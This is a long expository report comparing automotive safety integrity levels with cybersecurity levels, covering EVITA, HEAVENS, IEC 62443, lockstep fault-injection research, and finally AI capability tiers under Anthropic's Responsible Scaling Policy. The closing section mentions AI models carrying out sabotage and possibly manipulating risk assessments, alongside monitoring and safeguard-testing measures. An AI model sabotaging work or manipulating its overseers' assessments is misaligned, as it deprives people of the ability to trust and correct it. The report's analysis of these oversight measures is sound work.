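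The company could also use the ASIL to set a minimum CAL. For example, an ASIL D safety goal might require at least CAL 4 for the matching cybersecurity goal. The threat analysis could raise the CAL of other goals but never lower this one. Neither ISO 26262 nor the example in Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 contains such a rule. SAE's recommendation doesn't provide one either, because it covers when a company should do cybersecurity work, not how much.

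### What J3061 said about ASILs

J3061 appears to reject a direct conversion. LDRA's *Threats versus hazards* reports that the guidebook states there is "no direct correspondence" between an ASIL and the potential risk of a safety-related threat. This goes further than the familiar point that stolen data has no ASIL, because it concerns threats that can injure people, where a link should be easiest to find.

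LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, repeats the quotation in a white paper that cites the January 2016 issue of J3061, but this does not independently confirm the wording. Both versions begin with an ellipsis, so a condition or an explanation may be missing. SAE's public page for J3061, formally titled *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* (2016), does not include the sentence.

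That page does list many of the guidebook's tables. One rates attack potential and attack probability, another gives controllability classes for safety-related threats, and a third is part of a risk graph for those threats. None of the listed table titles mentions exposure. The guidebook seems to rate safety-related threats on a separate scale, which would make little sense if the rating could be derived from an ASIL. The tables make LDRA's quotation credible, but they do not confirm its wording or give SAE's reasons for it.

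The reasons are not hard to reconstruct from the way a team calculates an ASIL.

### An attacker chooses the moment

The fault that could make the imaginary car brake only while towing a trailer (S3, E2, C3) got ASIL B because towing is rare. That rating assumes that the timing of the fault is unrelated to what the car is doing. An attacker who controls the cellular unit can wait until the car's internal network shows that a trailer is connected, so exposure is in effect E4 and the event would get ASIL D.

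Not every attacker can watch the car so closely, and some malicious software might act at a fixed time. But if it acts in a million moving cars at once and 1% of them are towing, it still affects 10,000 cars with trailers. The attacker needs either to know when a car is towing or to reach many cars, and the cellular link can make both possible.

An attacker can also make an event harder to control than the team assumed when rating its controllability. Suppose a fault makes the car speed up gently on its own. Almost every driver would press the brake, so the team rates the event C1. An attacker with access to the internal network might cause the same acceleration and also block the braking messages, hide the warning light and keep the electric parking brake from engaging. The driver would then have no means of recovery, and the event would belong in C3.

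This argument applies less widely than the one about exposure, because it depends on which systems the attacker can reach. An attacker who controls only the engine controller may be unable to affect the brakes, particularly if a gateway separates the two. SAE lists controllability classes for safety-related threats, so it evidently thought that drivers could still help in some attacks. In self-driving cars, where nobody is ready to take over, *Autonomous Vehicle* describes the controllability level as extremely high even for ordinary faults. The difference between a fault and an attack is therefore smaller in these cars.

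The table shows how the ratings of five hazardous events change when a team assumes first an attacker who can choose when to attack, and then one who can also prevent recovery.

| Ratings for a fault | ASIL | Attacker chooses the moment (E4) | Attacker also prevents recovery (E4 and C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E2, C3 | B | D | D |
| S3, E4, C1 | B | B | D |
| S2, E3, C3 | B | C | C |
| S1, E4, C3 | B | B | B |
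| S3, E1, C2 | QM | C | D |

Four of the events start at ASIL B and end at B, C or D. A company cannot fix the mapping by raising every level by one, because the correct adjustment depends on ratings that cannot be recovered from the ASIL. The event that started as QM ends at D, the highest level. It had no ASIL, and so no safety goal, only because the situation was very rare and most drivers could cope with it.

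With E4 and C3 fixed, the sum is

$$S + 4 + 3 = S + 7,$$

so S1 always gives ASIL B, S2 gives C and S3 gives D. Once the attacker controls both timing and recovery, only severity is left. The team would do better to start from the severity rating than from the ASIL it calculated with that rating.

The calculation shows only that the ASIL of a safety goal includes reductions that a determined attacker can cancel. It is not a proposal to assign ASILs to attacks, since ISO 26262 defines the ASIL for malfunctions and a real attack may fall between the two assumptions.

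### Attacks have no stable rate

Engineers can check a design against the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT because a given type of transistor tends to wear out in much the same way in every car.

There is nothing comparable to count for attacks. Past incidents can sometimes be used to estimate probabilities, but Asplund, McDermid and colleagues say in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (2018) that this is often unrealistic because attackers invent methods that do not appear in historical data. In *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach* (2021), Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite consider unforeseeable threats highly likely over a vehicle's life, so a company can respond to some threats only after they appear.

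The answer also depends on which attacker the analysts assume. University of York's *Impact of security on safety* describes a hazard study of an experimental vehicle that included malicious acts among the possible causes of each hazard. The likelihood of a successful attack varied with the attacker's capability, so the team had to choose which attackers to assume, and it chose sophisticated ones.

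Timing makes the difference worse. The dangerous failures that 10 FIT permits would be spread over time, so the manufacturer could investigate the early ones and recall the cars before most of the others happened. An exploit could cause no harm for years and then affect thousands of cars in an afternoon.

This rules out translating the hardware targets. A supplier's contract could not sensibly specify a number of attacks per billion hours the way it can specify 10 FIT. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is the TAF.

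The lack of a measured rate is a weaker objection to deriving rigour. Programming errors have no stable rate either, so for them an ASIL grades the care taken, as a CAL does. Asplund and colleagues add that historical probabilities are often unrealistic for accidents in complex systems too, because these can arise from unexpected combinations of circumstances. The lack of a measured rate therefore does not by itself rule out a shared grade.

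### One exploit can defeat both halves

Decomposition relies on two protections failing independently. If both processors in the split brake controller accept any software update signed with the same secret key, an attacker who steals the key can replace both programs. The chance of losing both protections is then the chance that the key is stolen.

If the team had derived its CALs from the split ASILs, it would have lowered the rigour of both halves even though an attacker would still need only one exploit. It could avoid this by starting from the level in brackets, which is D in ASIL B(D), and lowering a CAL only if it could show that an attacker must break the two halves separately.

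Attackers can even exploit redundancy. Rosenstatter and Olovsson describe two redundant modules that each treat the other as active while an attacker sends the messages. Similarly, the second brake processor protects against unintended braking by cutting power to the valves. An attacker who forges a signal that the driver has released the pedal could use this protection to remove braking when the driver needs it. Asplund and colleagues warn that attackers may have a reason to endanger people if doing so triggers a safety response that compromises security.

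Rosenstatter and Olovsson point out that one exploit may also work on every vehicle that contains a supplier's product. ISO/SAE 21434 borrows severity classes that do not account for the number of vehicles, so this is more a shared weakness of the two scales than a difference between them.

### The lockstep experiments

Tests on real chips help determine whether a buyer can treat an ASIL D part as secure. Many microcontrollers for ASIL D systems have two processor cores that run the same program in lockstep, and a comparison circuit that raises an alarm if their results differ. If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the other still produces the correct result, so the chip detects the fault.

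In *Safety != Security*, Wiersma and Pareja (2017) used fault injection to attack two microcontrollers with the highest ASIL rating. Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can exploit. They first studied how the chips reacted to disturbances, then attacked debugging interfaces in a more realistic set-up. They concluded that the safety mechanisms did not adequately protect against fault injection and that the chips needed additional countermeasures.

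In a talk a few weeks earlier, Pareja and Wiersma (2017) said it was a common belief that lockstep would prevent such attacks, although the ASIL D requirements do not mention security. They had examined a few ASIL D chips from different vendors and unlocked the protected debug port on one of them. *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems* reports that the same line of research showed that lockstep failed to detect the disturbances, which let attackers skip program instructions.

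The sources do not establish why the comparison failed, but the design suggests one explanation. Two cores on a chip may share a power supply, so a voltage disturbance could make both skip the same instruction. Their results would still agree, and the comparison circuit would detect no error. If the skipped instruction was a password check, the chip would unlock without the correct password.

The attacks were also fairly quick. Each set-up took about a week to prepare, and once the researchers had found the right settings, they could repeat the attack in less than an hour. On the points scale in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434, a week scores 1. If an expert (6) uses specialised equipment (4) on his own chip (0) with public information (0), the total is 11, which counts as high feasibility.

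Wiersma and Pareja's results refute the belief that an ASIL D rating is enough to establish resistance to attack, but they support few broader conclusions. The paper covers two chips from 2017, and an attacker needs physical access to the hardware, although Wiersma and Pareja note that he can later use extracted software or keys to prepare a remote attack. They did not compare ASIL D chips with ordinary ones, so their results do not show whether lockstep made the attacks somewhat harder. Breier and Hou still cite the work in 2026 for the point that safety mechanisms do not provide such resistance by themselves.

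A buyer therefore cannot accept an ASIL D certificate in place of security evidence. This leaves open whether a manufacturer should demand more rigorous security work for a function because it is rated ASIL D, but if anything it makes the demand more reasonable, since the safety work will not have covered attacks.

### Harm without an ASIL, and ASILs without access

The scales also cover different sets of harms. The theft of drivers' location histories has no ASIL, but under the example in Annex E, the cybersecurity goal gets CAL 4 if the company rates the privacy harm as major or severe and the attack is over a network.

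Cobos and colleagues list other harms that safety analysis leaves out, including fraudulent payments and the loss of functions that matter to the driver but don't affect safety. They also mention kidnapping, which endangers life but can happen without any fault in the car. For example, a stolen location history could help a kidnapper find a victim.

A high ASIL can also occur with a modest CAL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists airbags that deploy without cause as a typical ASIL D hazard. If an attacker could trigger the airbags only by connecting equipment to the airbag controller by hand, Annex E would give the cybersecurity goal CAL 2, because the impact is severe but the attack vector is physical.

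For each ASIL, the table shows every CAL that Annex E could give to an attack causing the same injuries. The second column lists the severities that can produce that ASIL.

| ASIL | Severity | Physical | Local | Adjacent | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | S3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | S2 or S3 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4 |
| B | S1 to S3 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| A | S1 to S3 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
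| QM | S0 to S3 | None–2 | None–3 | None–4 | None–4 |

ASIL D excludes only CAL 1. ASILs A and B allow the same range of CALs, so knowing which of the two applies does not help determine the CAL. These ranges account only for injuries, and the impact rating may be higher if the same attack also exposes private data.

A rule setting a minimum CAL for each ASIL therefore looks weak. To agree with Annex E in every case, the minimum would have to be CAL 2 for ASIL D and CAL 1 for ASIL A, B and C, which is too low to be of much use. A minimum of CAL 4 for ASIL D would add two levels of work to the airbag controller, which nobody can reach remotely. A company might choose to accept that extra work, but the rule would reflect the company's caution rather than a relationship between the scales.

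One weakness of the airbag example is that it depends on how Annex E treats physical access. Breier and Hou have shown that a physical attack on one unit can expose a key for a whole fleet, so CAL 2 may be too low for some hardware attacks. A company that replaced the attack vector with a better measure of reach might find that its ASIL D goals clustered near the top of the CAL scale. The location data example would still hold, since no version of the ASIL covers privacy.

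A further problem arises when a team looks at components instead of goals. A simple failure in the imaginary car's cellular unit might injure nobody, so the unit's own functions could be QM, yet the attack on the brakes begins there. According to the summary in ANSI's *Cybersecurity cyber physical vehicle systems*, the later edition of J3061 tells designers to consider whether someone could use a system as a "stepping stone" to attack another. A team that set each component's CAL from that component's ASIL would put the least work into securing the cellular unit.

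Rosenstatter and Olovsson conclude that security alone needs more than one number. They propose six levels for each module, covering properties such as integrity, confidentiality and availability. In their example, a module scores 3 out of 4 for integrity and 0 for confidentiality. They add the ASIL to the same chart as a seventh row so that engineers can see where safety and security requirements might interfere, but they do not convert it into any of the security levels.

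### What a team can carry over

A cybersecurity level cannot be fully derived from an ASIL, and scope and exposure alone are enough to show this. An ASIL leaves out some harms and the attacker's access. It is also lowered for rare situations, and an attacker can cancel that reduction. Controllability is a further obstacle where the attacker can interfere with recovery. The arguments about frequency and independence only rule out applying hardware targets to attacks and using split ASILs.

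There is still a case for analysing the threats to any function with an ASIL, and a team can still copy severity ratings from the hazard analysis into the threat analysis. However, a safety goal takes the highest ASIL among its hazardous events, and the worst injuries may belong to a different event. Suppose one hazard has an event rated S2, E4 and C3 (ASIL C) and another rated S3, E2 and C2 (ASIL A). The safety goal gets ASIL C from the first event, but an attacker would aim for the second, which has the worse injuries. The team should therefore use the hazard's highest severity in any situation, including events rated QM. A list of safety goals alone would omit some deadly events because they are rare.

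An ASIL D goal always has severity S3, so the impact is severe. This means TAF 3 for a company that accepts only risk values of 1 and 2. An ASIL D rating is thus a better guide to how strong the protection should be than to how rigorous the work should be. To set the CAL, the team still needs the attack vector, and once it has both the severity and the vector, it no longer needs the ASIL.

Evidence is easier to share between safety and cybersecurity work than levels are. Cobos and colleagues want companies to reuse arguments and evidence from a car's safety case, where possible, when they argue that the car is secure. LDRA says that J3061 and ISO 26262 are similar enough for one test team to serve both, and that the same tools can support both processes, though it has an interest in selling those tools. EE World expects the safety and security analyses to run in parallel because they need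 different engineering skills. Asplund and colleagues report the stronger objection that merging the disciplines is fundamentally flawed because it could compromise the techniques of either one. They prefer to keep the analyses separate and exchange results early.

One of their examples shows how such an exchange can catch a problem. Security engineers on a ship wanted a password on a control that temporarily makes the engines more efficient, with a lockout after repeated mistakes. The safety engineers realised that the crew might need the control in an emergency and could lock themselves out. The two groups settled on a physical lock for the room, even though it would not record who had used the control. A high level on either scale would have called for more careful work on the password, which might have improved the lockout without revealing the danger to the crew.

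Asplund and colleagues also estimate how much early exchange could save. In an ordinary project at one of their organisations, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of those affected safety in unexpected ways. They say that rework can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work, so they put the saving at 0.16 × 0.05 × 25, or 20%. This is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because they apply the highest rework cost to every conflict and assume that the exchange catches them all. The figure also comes from one project outside the car industry, so a car maker would have to count its own conflicts to know whether it could save nearly as much.

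## What happened when engineers tried to join or translate the scales?

By the time ISO/SAE 21434 appeared in 2021, engineers had spent more than ten years trying to grade attacks the way ISO 26262 grades malfunctions. Some added attackers to the hazard analysis, and others built a second scale modelled on the ASIL. Today's standards use several of their ideas but do not grade attacks and malfunctions on a single scale.

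### EVITA: an attacker in the safety formula

The European Commission part-funded the EVITA project, whose partners included BMW, Bosch and Continental. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) describes how the project took the severity classes from a draft of ISO 26262 and added separate ratings for privacy, financial and operational harm. EVITA rates harm to several vehicles one grade higher than the same harm to one, so fatal crashes in several cars have their own class, 4.

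The EVITA project assumed that somebody will attempt any attack that is possible and offers even a small benefit, so its likelihood rating considered only whether the attack would succeed. EVITA estimated this with a points method much like the one in ISO/SAE 21434, then ranked attack probability from 1 to 5. An attack worth fewer than 10 points gets a 5, the highest rank, and one worth 25 or more gets a 1.

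EVITA's own table gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to three months and 17 for one that takes up to six. Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce the table with 10 points for six months instead of 17. ISO/SAE 21434 has no three-month step, so its score jumps from 4 to 17 after the first month.

An attack tree then combines the probabilities of an attack's steps. If the attacker needs every step, the attack gets the lowest of these probabilities, and if any one step is enough, it gets the highest. For example, an attacker could make a car brake by sending it a false emergency warning that seems to come from a vehicle just ahead. This requires faking both the radio message (8 points, probability 5) and the satellite positioning signal (11 points, probability 4), so the attack has a probability of 4.

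For threats to safety, a table combines severity $S$, attack probability $A$ and controllability $C$. Controllability runs from 1, where a normal human response can usually avoid the accident, to 4, where no human response makes any difference. The whole table follows one sum:

$$R = S + A + C - 4$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 7 become "7+", a level the project thought few people would accept. An ASIL is also a sum of three class numbers, so EVITA in effect kept the form of the ASIL and replaced exposure with attack probability. For privacy, financial and operational harm, EVITA used the same sum with controllability fixed at 1.

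Each attack therefore gets four risk levels, one for each kind of harm, and no single grade combines them. The project used the levels to decide which branches of an attack tree to cut first, but they did not determine how carefully the work had to be done. Even for setting these priorities, the highest level alone was not enough, because a lower risk that appears in many attack trees can matter as much as a high one that appears once.

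### Two ratings for one attack

EVITA rated unauthorised braking twice and got very different results. In the project report, Ruddle and colleagues gave it severity 4, controllability 3 and attack probability 4, which makes a safety risk of 7. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues gave it the same attack probability but severity 2 and controllability 2, which makes a safety risk of 4. All six of the paper's authors had also worked on the project report.

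The paper does not explain the difference. It describes automatic braking as preliminary braking before the driver responds, and says the driver must always be able to control the car. If an attacker could trigger only that much braking, the milder ratings would be reasonable.

The place of the attack matters too. The project report lowers controllability to 2 when the attacker uses the braking attack to disrupt traffic, because he would probably do this in a city. An attacker who wants to kill people would choose a motorway. EVITA had removed exposure from the formula, but the analyst still had to decide where the attack takes place.

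### Attackers in the hazard analysis

Other engineers tried to extend the safety process directly. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Automotive Embedded Systems* (Islam, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2016) describes two of these proposals. In 2012, Burton and colleagues suggested that the hazard analysis treat "security hazards", which arise from deliberate manipulation, as a third major type of hazard. In 2015, Macher and colleagues published a method called SAHARA (not Kemmann's method of the same name). It rates a threat only by the attacker's expertise and equipment, and gives impact a single value.

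Islam and colleagues thought SAHARA might be too simple. They preferred a separate security analysis in parallel with the safety analysis, because the two need different expertise. Their own scheme, from the HEAVENS project, which involved Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology, still copies the ASIL closely. Its five security levels are QM, Low, Medium, High and Critical. QM means the same as in ISO 26262, so a threat rated QM gets no security requirements.

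### How HEAVENS calculates a level

The threat level depends on the sum of four factors, each scored from 0 to 3: expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A sum of 0 or 1 means a Critical threat, 2 or 3 High, 4 to 6 Medium, 7 to 9 Low, and anything higher None. Islam and colleagues leave out the time an attack takes, arguing that it follows from the other factors.

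For impact, the team scores safety ($i_s$), financial ($i_f$), operational ($i_o$) and privacy or legal harm ($i_p$) as 0, 1, 10 or 100, and then calculates

$$I = 10\,(i_s + i_f) + i_o + i_p.$$

A sum of 1,000 or more is Critical, 100 to 999 High, 20 to 99 Medium, 1 to 19 Low, and 0 None. The weights reflect several value judgements. A possibly fatal crash and a loss that threatens a company's existence both score 1,000. The worst privacy violation scores 100, the same as a severe injury that the victim will probably survive. Privacy and operational harm together cannot exceed 200, so they never reach Critical without injuries or financial loss. A company can change the weights, but its levels can then no longer be compared with anyone else's.

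The security level comes from this table:

| Threat level | Impact: None | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | QM | QM | QM | QM | Low |
| Low | QM | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | QM | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| High | QM | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Critical | Low | Medium | High | High | Critical |

Islam and colleagues tried the scheme on a truck's speed limiter, where an attacker could tamper with the number that converts sensor pulses into a speed. They scored the threat 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is Medium, and the impact 10 × (0 + 1) + 100 + 10 = 120, which is High. The resulting security level was Medium. They scored safety at 0 because they thought the probability of an injury was close to zero. But the safety rating is meant to describe severity, not likelihood, and a truck that travels too fast can hurt people.

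HEAVENS has no controllability rating, and its levels have few consequences. Every threat above QM gets a high-level requirement, such as ensuring the integrity of the conversion factor, worded the same for Low as for Critical. The level is supposed to guide the choice of protection later, but Islam and colleagues left that step to future work and assurance to the Common Criteria. A HEAVENS level is therefore more like a TAF, which grades the strength of protection, than a CAL.

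### The brakes on five scales

The forged braking command in the imaginary car shows how far the schemes differ. Before anyone has found a way into the cellular unit, the attack scores 26 points, so its EVITA probability is 1. Severity is 4 because the cellular link could expose many cars. Controllability gets the worst class, as it did for the ASIL, which is 4 in EVITA. The safety risk is 4 + 1 + 4 − 4 = 5.

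In HEAVENS, the attack scores 2 for needing an expert, 1 for needing a restricted specification, and 0 for access and equipment. The total of 3 makes the threat level High, and a fatal crash makes the impact Critical. The HEAVENS table combines these into a security level of High.

Once a researcher publishes instructions for the attack, it scores only 4 points. EVITA's probability rises to 5 and its risk to 7+. In HEAVENS, only the attacker's proficiency still adds to the sum, which falls to 1, and both the threat level and the security level become Critical.

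| Scale | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL for unintended braking by malfunction | D | D |
| CAL under Annex E | 4 | 4 |
| Risk value in ISO/SAE 21434, by the points method (1 to 5) | 2 | 5 |
| EVITA safety risk (0 to 7+) | 5 | 7+ |
| HEAVENS security level (QM to Critical) | High | Critical |

The risk value starts near the bottom of its scale because 17 of the 26 points come from the six months that the attack takes. HEAVENS leaves time out of its rating, so its security level starts much higher. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their security level is much more dynamic than an ASIL. Like the risk value, it is therefore a poor basis for decisions that a company cannot easily change later.

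### J3061 and the missing integrity level

SAE J3061, published in January 2016, was the first document to present such methods to the whole industry. It described HEAVENS as one possible approach and evidently drew on EVITA too. EVITA's report has tables on the same subjects as those SAE lists for rating safety-related threats. EVITA's formula also leaves out exposure, which would explain why SAE's table titles do not mention it.

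SAE also envisaged a cybersecurity integrity level to be used alongside the ASIL. But shortly after J3061 appeared, ISO and SAE formed a joint task force to write its replacement, ISO/SAE 21434, and the decision on any new level passed to that group. The mandatory parts of the new standard do not include one.

### From a level to a list of requirements

While the task force was at work, Rosenstatter and Olovsson examined how a company could use a security level. EVITA and HEAVENS both produce levels, but neither connects a level to a fixed set of requirements, so a supplier whose brake controller is rated "High" still does not know which requirements to meet.

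They found a better model in IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems. Its security levels describe the attacker that a system should resist. Level 0 has no particular requirements. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources and strong motivation.

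The standard assigns each zone of a plant a separate level for each of seven basic requirements, such as control over who can log in, restriction of data flows and availability of resources. In one example, a basic process control zone needs level 3 for restricted data flow but level 2 for identification. A table for each basic requirement lists the measures required at each level, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

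IEC 62443 also distinguishes the level a zone needs (target), the level a component can provide (capability) and the level the finished design reaches (achieved). If a component's capability falls short of the target, engineers compensate with other measures. Rosenstatter and Olovsson want car makers to use the same distinction, so that a supplier can sell a part with a stated capability and the buyer can compare it with the target.

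They sketch how such a mapping could work for authenticity. At level 1, the brake controller might check who produced a software update when installing it. At level 3, it might repeat the check every time it starts. At level 4, it might also verify the origin of the messages it exchanges with other parts of the braking system.

Filling in the rest of the table is harder, for several practical reasons:

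- **Age**: up to 25 years can pass between the design of a security function and the end of the vehicle's life. An encryption method that satisfies level 3 at the start may be broken long before then.
- **Other standards**: heavy vehicles have to follow SAE J1939, which fixes the exact content of messages on their internal network. Their makers may not change those messages, so a rule that requires encryption at some level would conflict with it.
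- **Repairs**: an authorised workshop has to be able to replace a part and its cryptographic keys, sometimes without an internet connection.
- **Detail**: strict requirements can prevent a supplier from using a better solution, but loose ones leave the buyer to assess every supplier's individual design.

Rosenstatter and Olovsson suggest keeping the requirements for each level stable and listing suitable mechanisms separately, with version numbers, so that the list can change as encryption methods age. They leave the requirements themselves to future work. In 2013, Kiening and colleagues had already defined five levels for the units that vehicles use to communicate with each other and with roadside equipment, set minimum requirements for each level and matched the levels to those of the Common Criteria. Their task was easier because they only had to write requirements for one kind of product.

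### Tying a security level to a SIL

Factories and chemical plants use IEC 62443 alongside IEC 61508, so the question of how to translate between the scales comes up there too. Both standards have four levels above zero, but a SIL 3 shutdown function does not necessarily need security level 3.

The numbers are not comparable, because a SIL limits the rate of failure, while each higher security level assumes a more capable attacker. Nobody has established how many fewer attacks succeed at each higher level. The rule also does not specify which of the seven levels should be 3. The shutdown function depends on genuine commands and available equipment, but an outsider who can read the reactor's pressure may not affect it at all.

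Another approach is to adjust the SIL for security. Suppose a shutdown function fails on one demand in 2,000, which is within the range for SIL 3. Suppose also that an attacker has disabled it on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. The chance that it does not work is then about

$$0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.0105,$$

which is within the range for SIL 1. The calculation usefully shows how little a very reliable function is worth if an attacker can easily turn it off. However, the result depends almost entirely on the 1%, for which there is rarely any evidence. An attacker could also disable the function first and then cause the emergency himself. The function would fail every time he did this, so the rate of attacks would matter much more than the rate of hardware failures.

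### What ISO/SAE 21434 kept

ISO/SAE 21434 kept EVITA's four kinds of harm and offers a similar points method, but its risk matrix does not include controllability. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) identified 12 changes HEAVENS would need to comply with the new standard. The most telling was to rename the security level a "risk value", because the standard has no concept of a security level.

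The CAL fitted poorly into a standard that lets companies choose their own rating rules. A mandatory CAL would have required agreement on how to set it and what work each level demands. The working group put the concept in an informative annex, which let it publish the standard without settling either point. No published record gives the committee's full reasons, but the later difficulty of defining the CAL for both chips and whole cars in PAS 8475 suggests that they were good.

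Lautenbach and colleagues also proposed five changes after companies that used HEAVENS complained that the analysis was slow and its results inconsistent. Teams had to take every combination of asset and threat through the whole procedure before they could discard it. They also argued at length about the window of opportunity, which combines how close an attacker must get with how long the attacker has, so the new version rates these separately. Some users were confused that a higher threat level had a lower score, so the new version reverses the scoring.

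Lautenbach and colleagues suggest a rough first pass for HEAVENS that considers only impact and access, which a team can establish quickly. A threat counts as low if it requires physical access and high if an attacker can carry it out remotely. Annex E uses almost the same two inputs for the CAL, but it uses them because they will not change during development.

HEAVENS is still used to rate risk. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, the documentation of a commercial analysis tool, uses the HEAVENS threat, impact and security levels. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) adapts the threat level to the feasibility ratings of ISO/SAE 21434. The problem that Rosenstatter and Olovsson described has also persisted. Messnarz considers the standard's framework insufficient for deriving concrete methods at the supplier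 level, and offers a case study with practical steps to fill the gap.

### Two safety scales that do not match

Converting between an ASIL and a SIL is also difficult, though it should be much easier than converting between an ASIL and a CAL, because the ASIL descends directly from the SIL and both grade protection against malfunctions. There is practical demand for such a conversion because car makers have pushed chip makers to develop advanced parts under ISO 26262, and makers of industrial equipment would like to reuse them under IEC 61508, particularly when other chips are scarce.

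For functions that work continuously, IEC 61508 permits 10 to 100 dangerous failures per billion hours at SIL 3 and 1 to 10 at SIL 4. The limit for ASIL D is 10, so by this measure ASIL D reaches SIL 4. But ASIL D also requires protection to cover 99% of hardware faults, which corresponds to SIL 3.

| ASIL | By failure rate | By coverage of faults | Cautious conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
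| C | SIL 3 | Between SIL 2 and SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| B | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| A | No target | No target | Below SIL 1 |

Even the failure rates are not quite comparable. The ISO 26262 figure includes certain combinations of two faults that the IEC 61508 figure leaves out, so a part that just meets a limit of 100 under ISO 26262 can have a lower figure under IEC 61508. This makes a conversion by failure rate somewhat safer than it looks.

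The main argument for the cautious conversion is that SIL 4 requires enough redundancy for a system to keep working after a fault, while a car can often meet ASIL D by detecting the fault and switching the function off. Switching off is safe in some industries but not in others. A train can stop when it detects a failure, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

The cautious conversion also has drawbacks. It puts ASIL B and ASIL C one SIL apart, although both have the same limit on hardware failures, and it gives ASIL A no SIL unless engineers analyse the part again. It covers only random hardware failures, so a manufacturer that puts an ASIL D chip into an industrial controller still has to show that the controller's architecture and development process meet the requirements for SIL 3.

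## What do today's AI capability tiers grade?

AI developers also sort their models into capability tiers, according to the harm that a model's abilities could enable, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. A capability threshold marks where a tier begins. When a model crosses one, the developer mainly has to strengthen the safeguards around it. Higher tiers rarely require better evidence that the safeguards work, so a tier is more like a TAF than a CAL.

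*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares AI developers' safety policies. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published such a policy by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first edition in 2024.

### What the tests measure

A car maker can rate a hazard before the design exists, but nobody can work out an AI model's abilities even from a finished design. The developer has to train and test each new model before learning its tier.

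Most AI capability tiers treat the model as an attacker's tool and use tests to estimate how much easier it makes an attack on something else, whereas a car maker's threat analysis treats the car as the target. The attack on the imaginary car's brakes scored 26 points, mostly because it took an expert up to six months. If an AI model let a merely proficient attacker (3 points) do the same in a week (1) with the same restricted specification (3), the score would fall to 7 and the risk value would rise from 2 to 5, as it did when a researcher published instructions. The same model could lower the scores for attacks on every other maker's cars at the same time.

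A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since a better prompt might have succeeded. In the history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the first year left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of substantially underestimating a model's abilities was low.

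### Anthropic: from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic based its original AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the American grades for laboratories that handle microbes, which require stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. At level 1, staff can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench, while level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires sealed rooms and often full-body suits with their own air supply. ASLs similarly required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. They are not based on SILs and never included a target failure rate.

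According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 3.0, a February 2026 rewrite, loosened this connection. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company remains free to pause when it sees fit.

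The policy has four thresholds. Anthropic calls the first two CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
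| CB-2: novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections of at least the same strength, over more kinds of use | The same argument for much stronger attackers |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
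| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attempts to break its own safeguards | Strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The ASL-3 protections include access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, measures against theft, and classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content.

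At higher thresholds, the recommended protection is stronger and is meant to stop stronger attackers. It is less clear whether the recommended evidence is also more rigorous, because the phrase "strong argument" appears in all four recommendations. The misalignment recommendation does describe a gradual increase, from a fairly simple case while the risk is only plausible to one with more kinds of evidence once the risk is harder to exclude. For automated research, Anthropic asks for "very high evidentiary standards" because AI systems may by then do much of the work behind the risk assessment and could manipulate it. Unlike the ASIL tables, neither passage specifies which methods would be enough.

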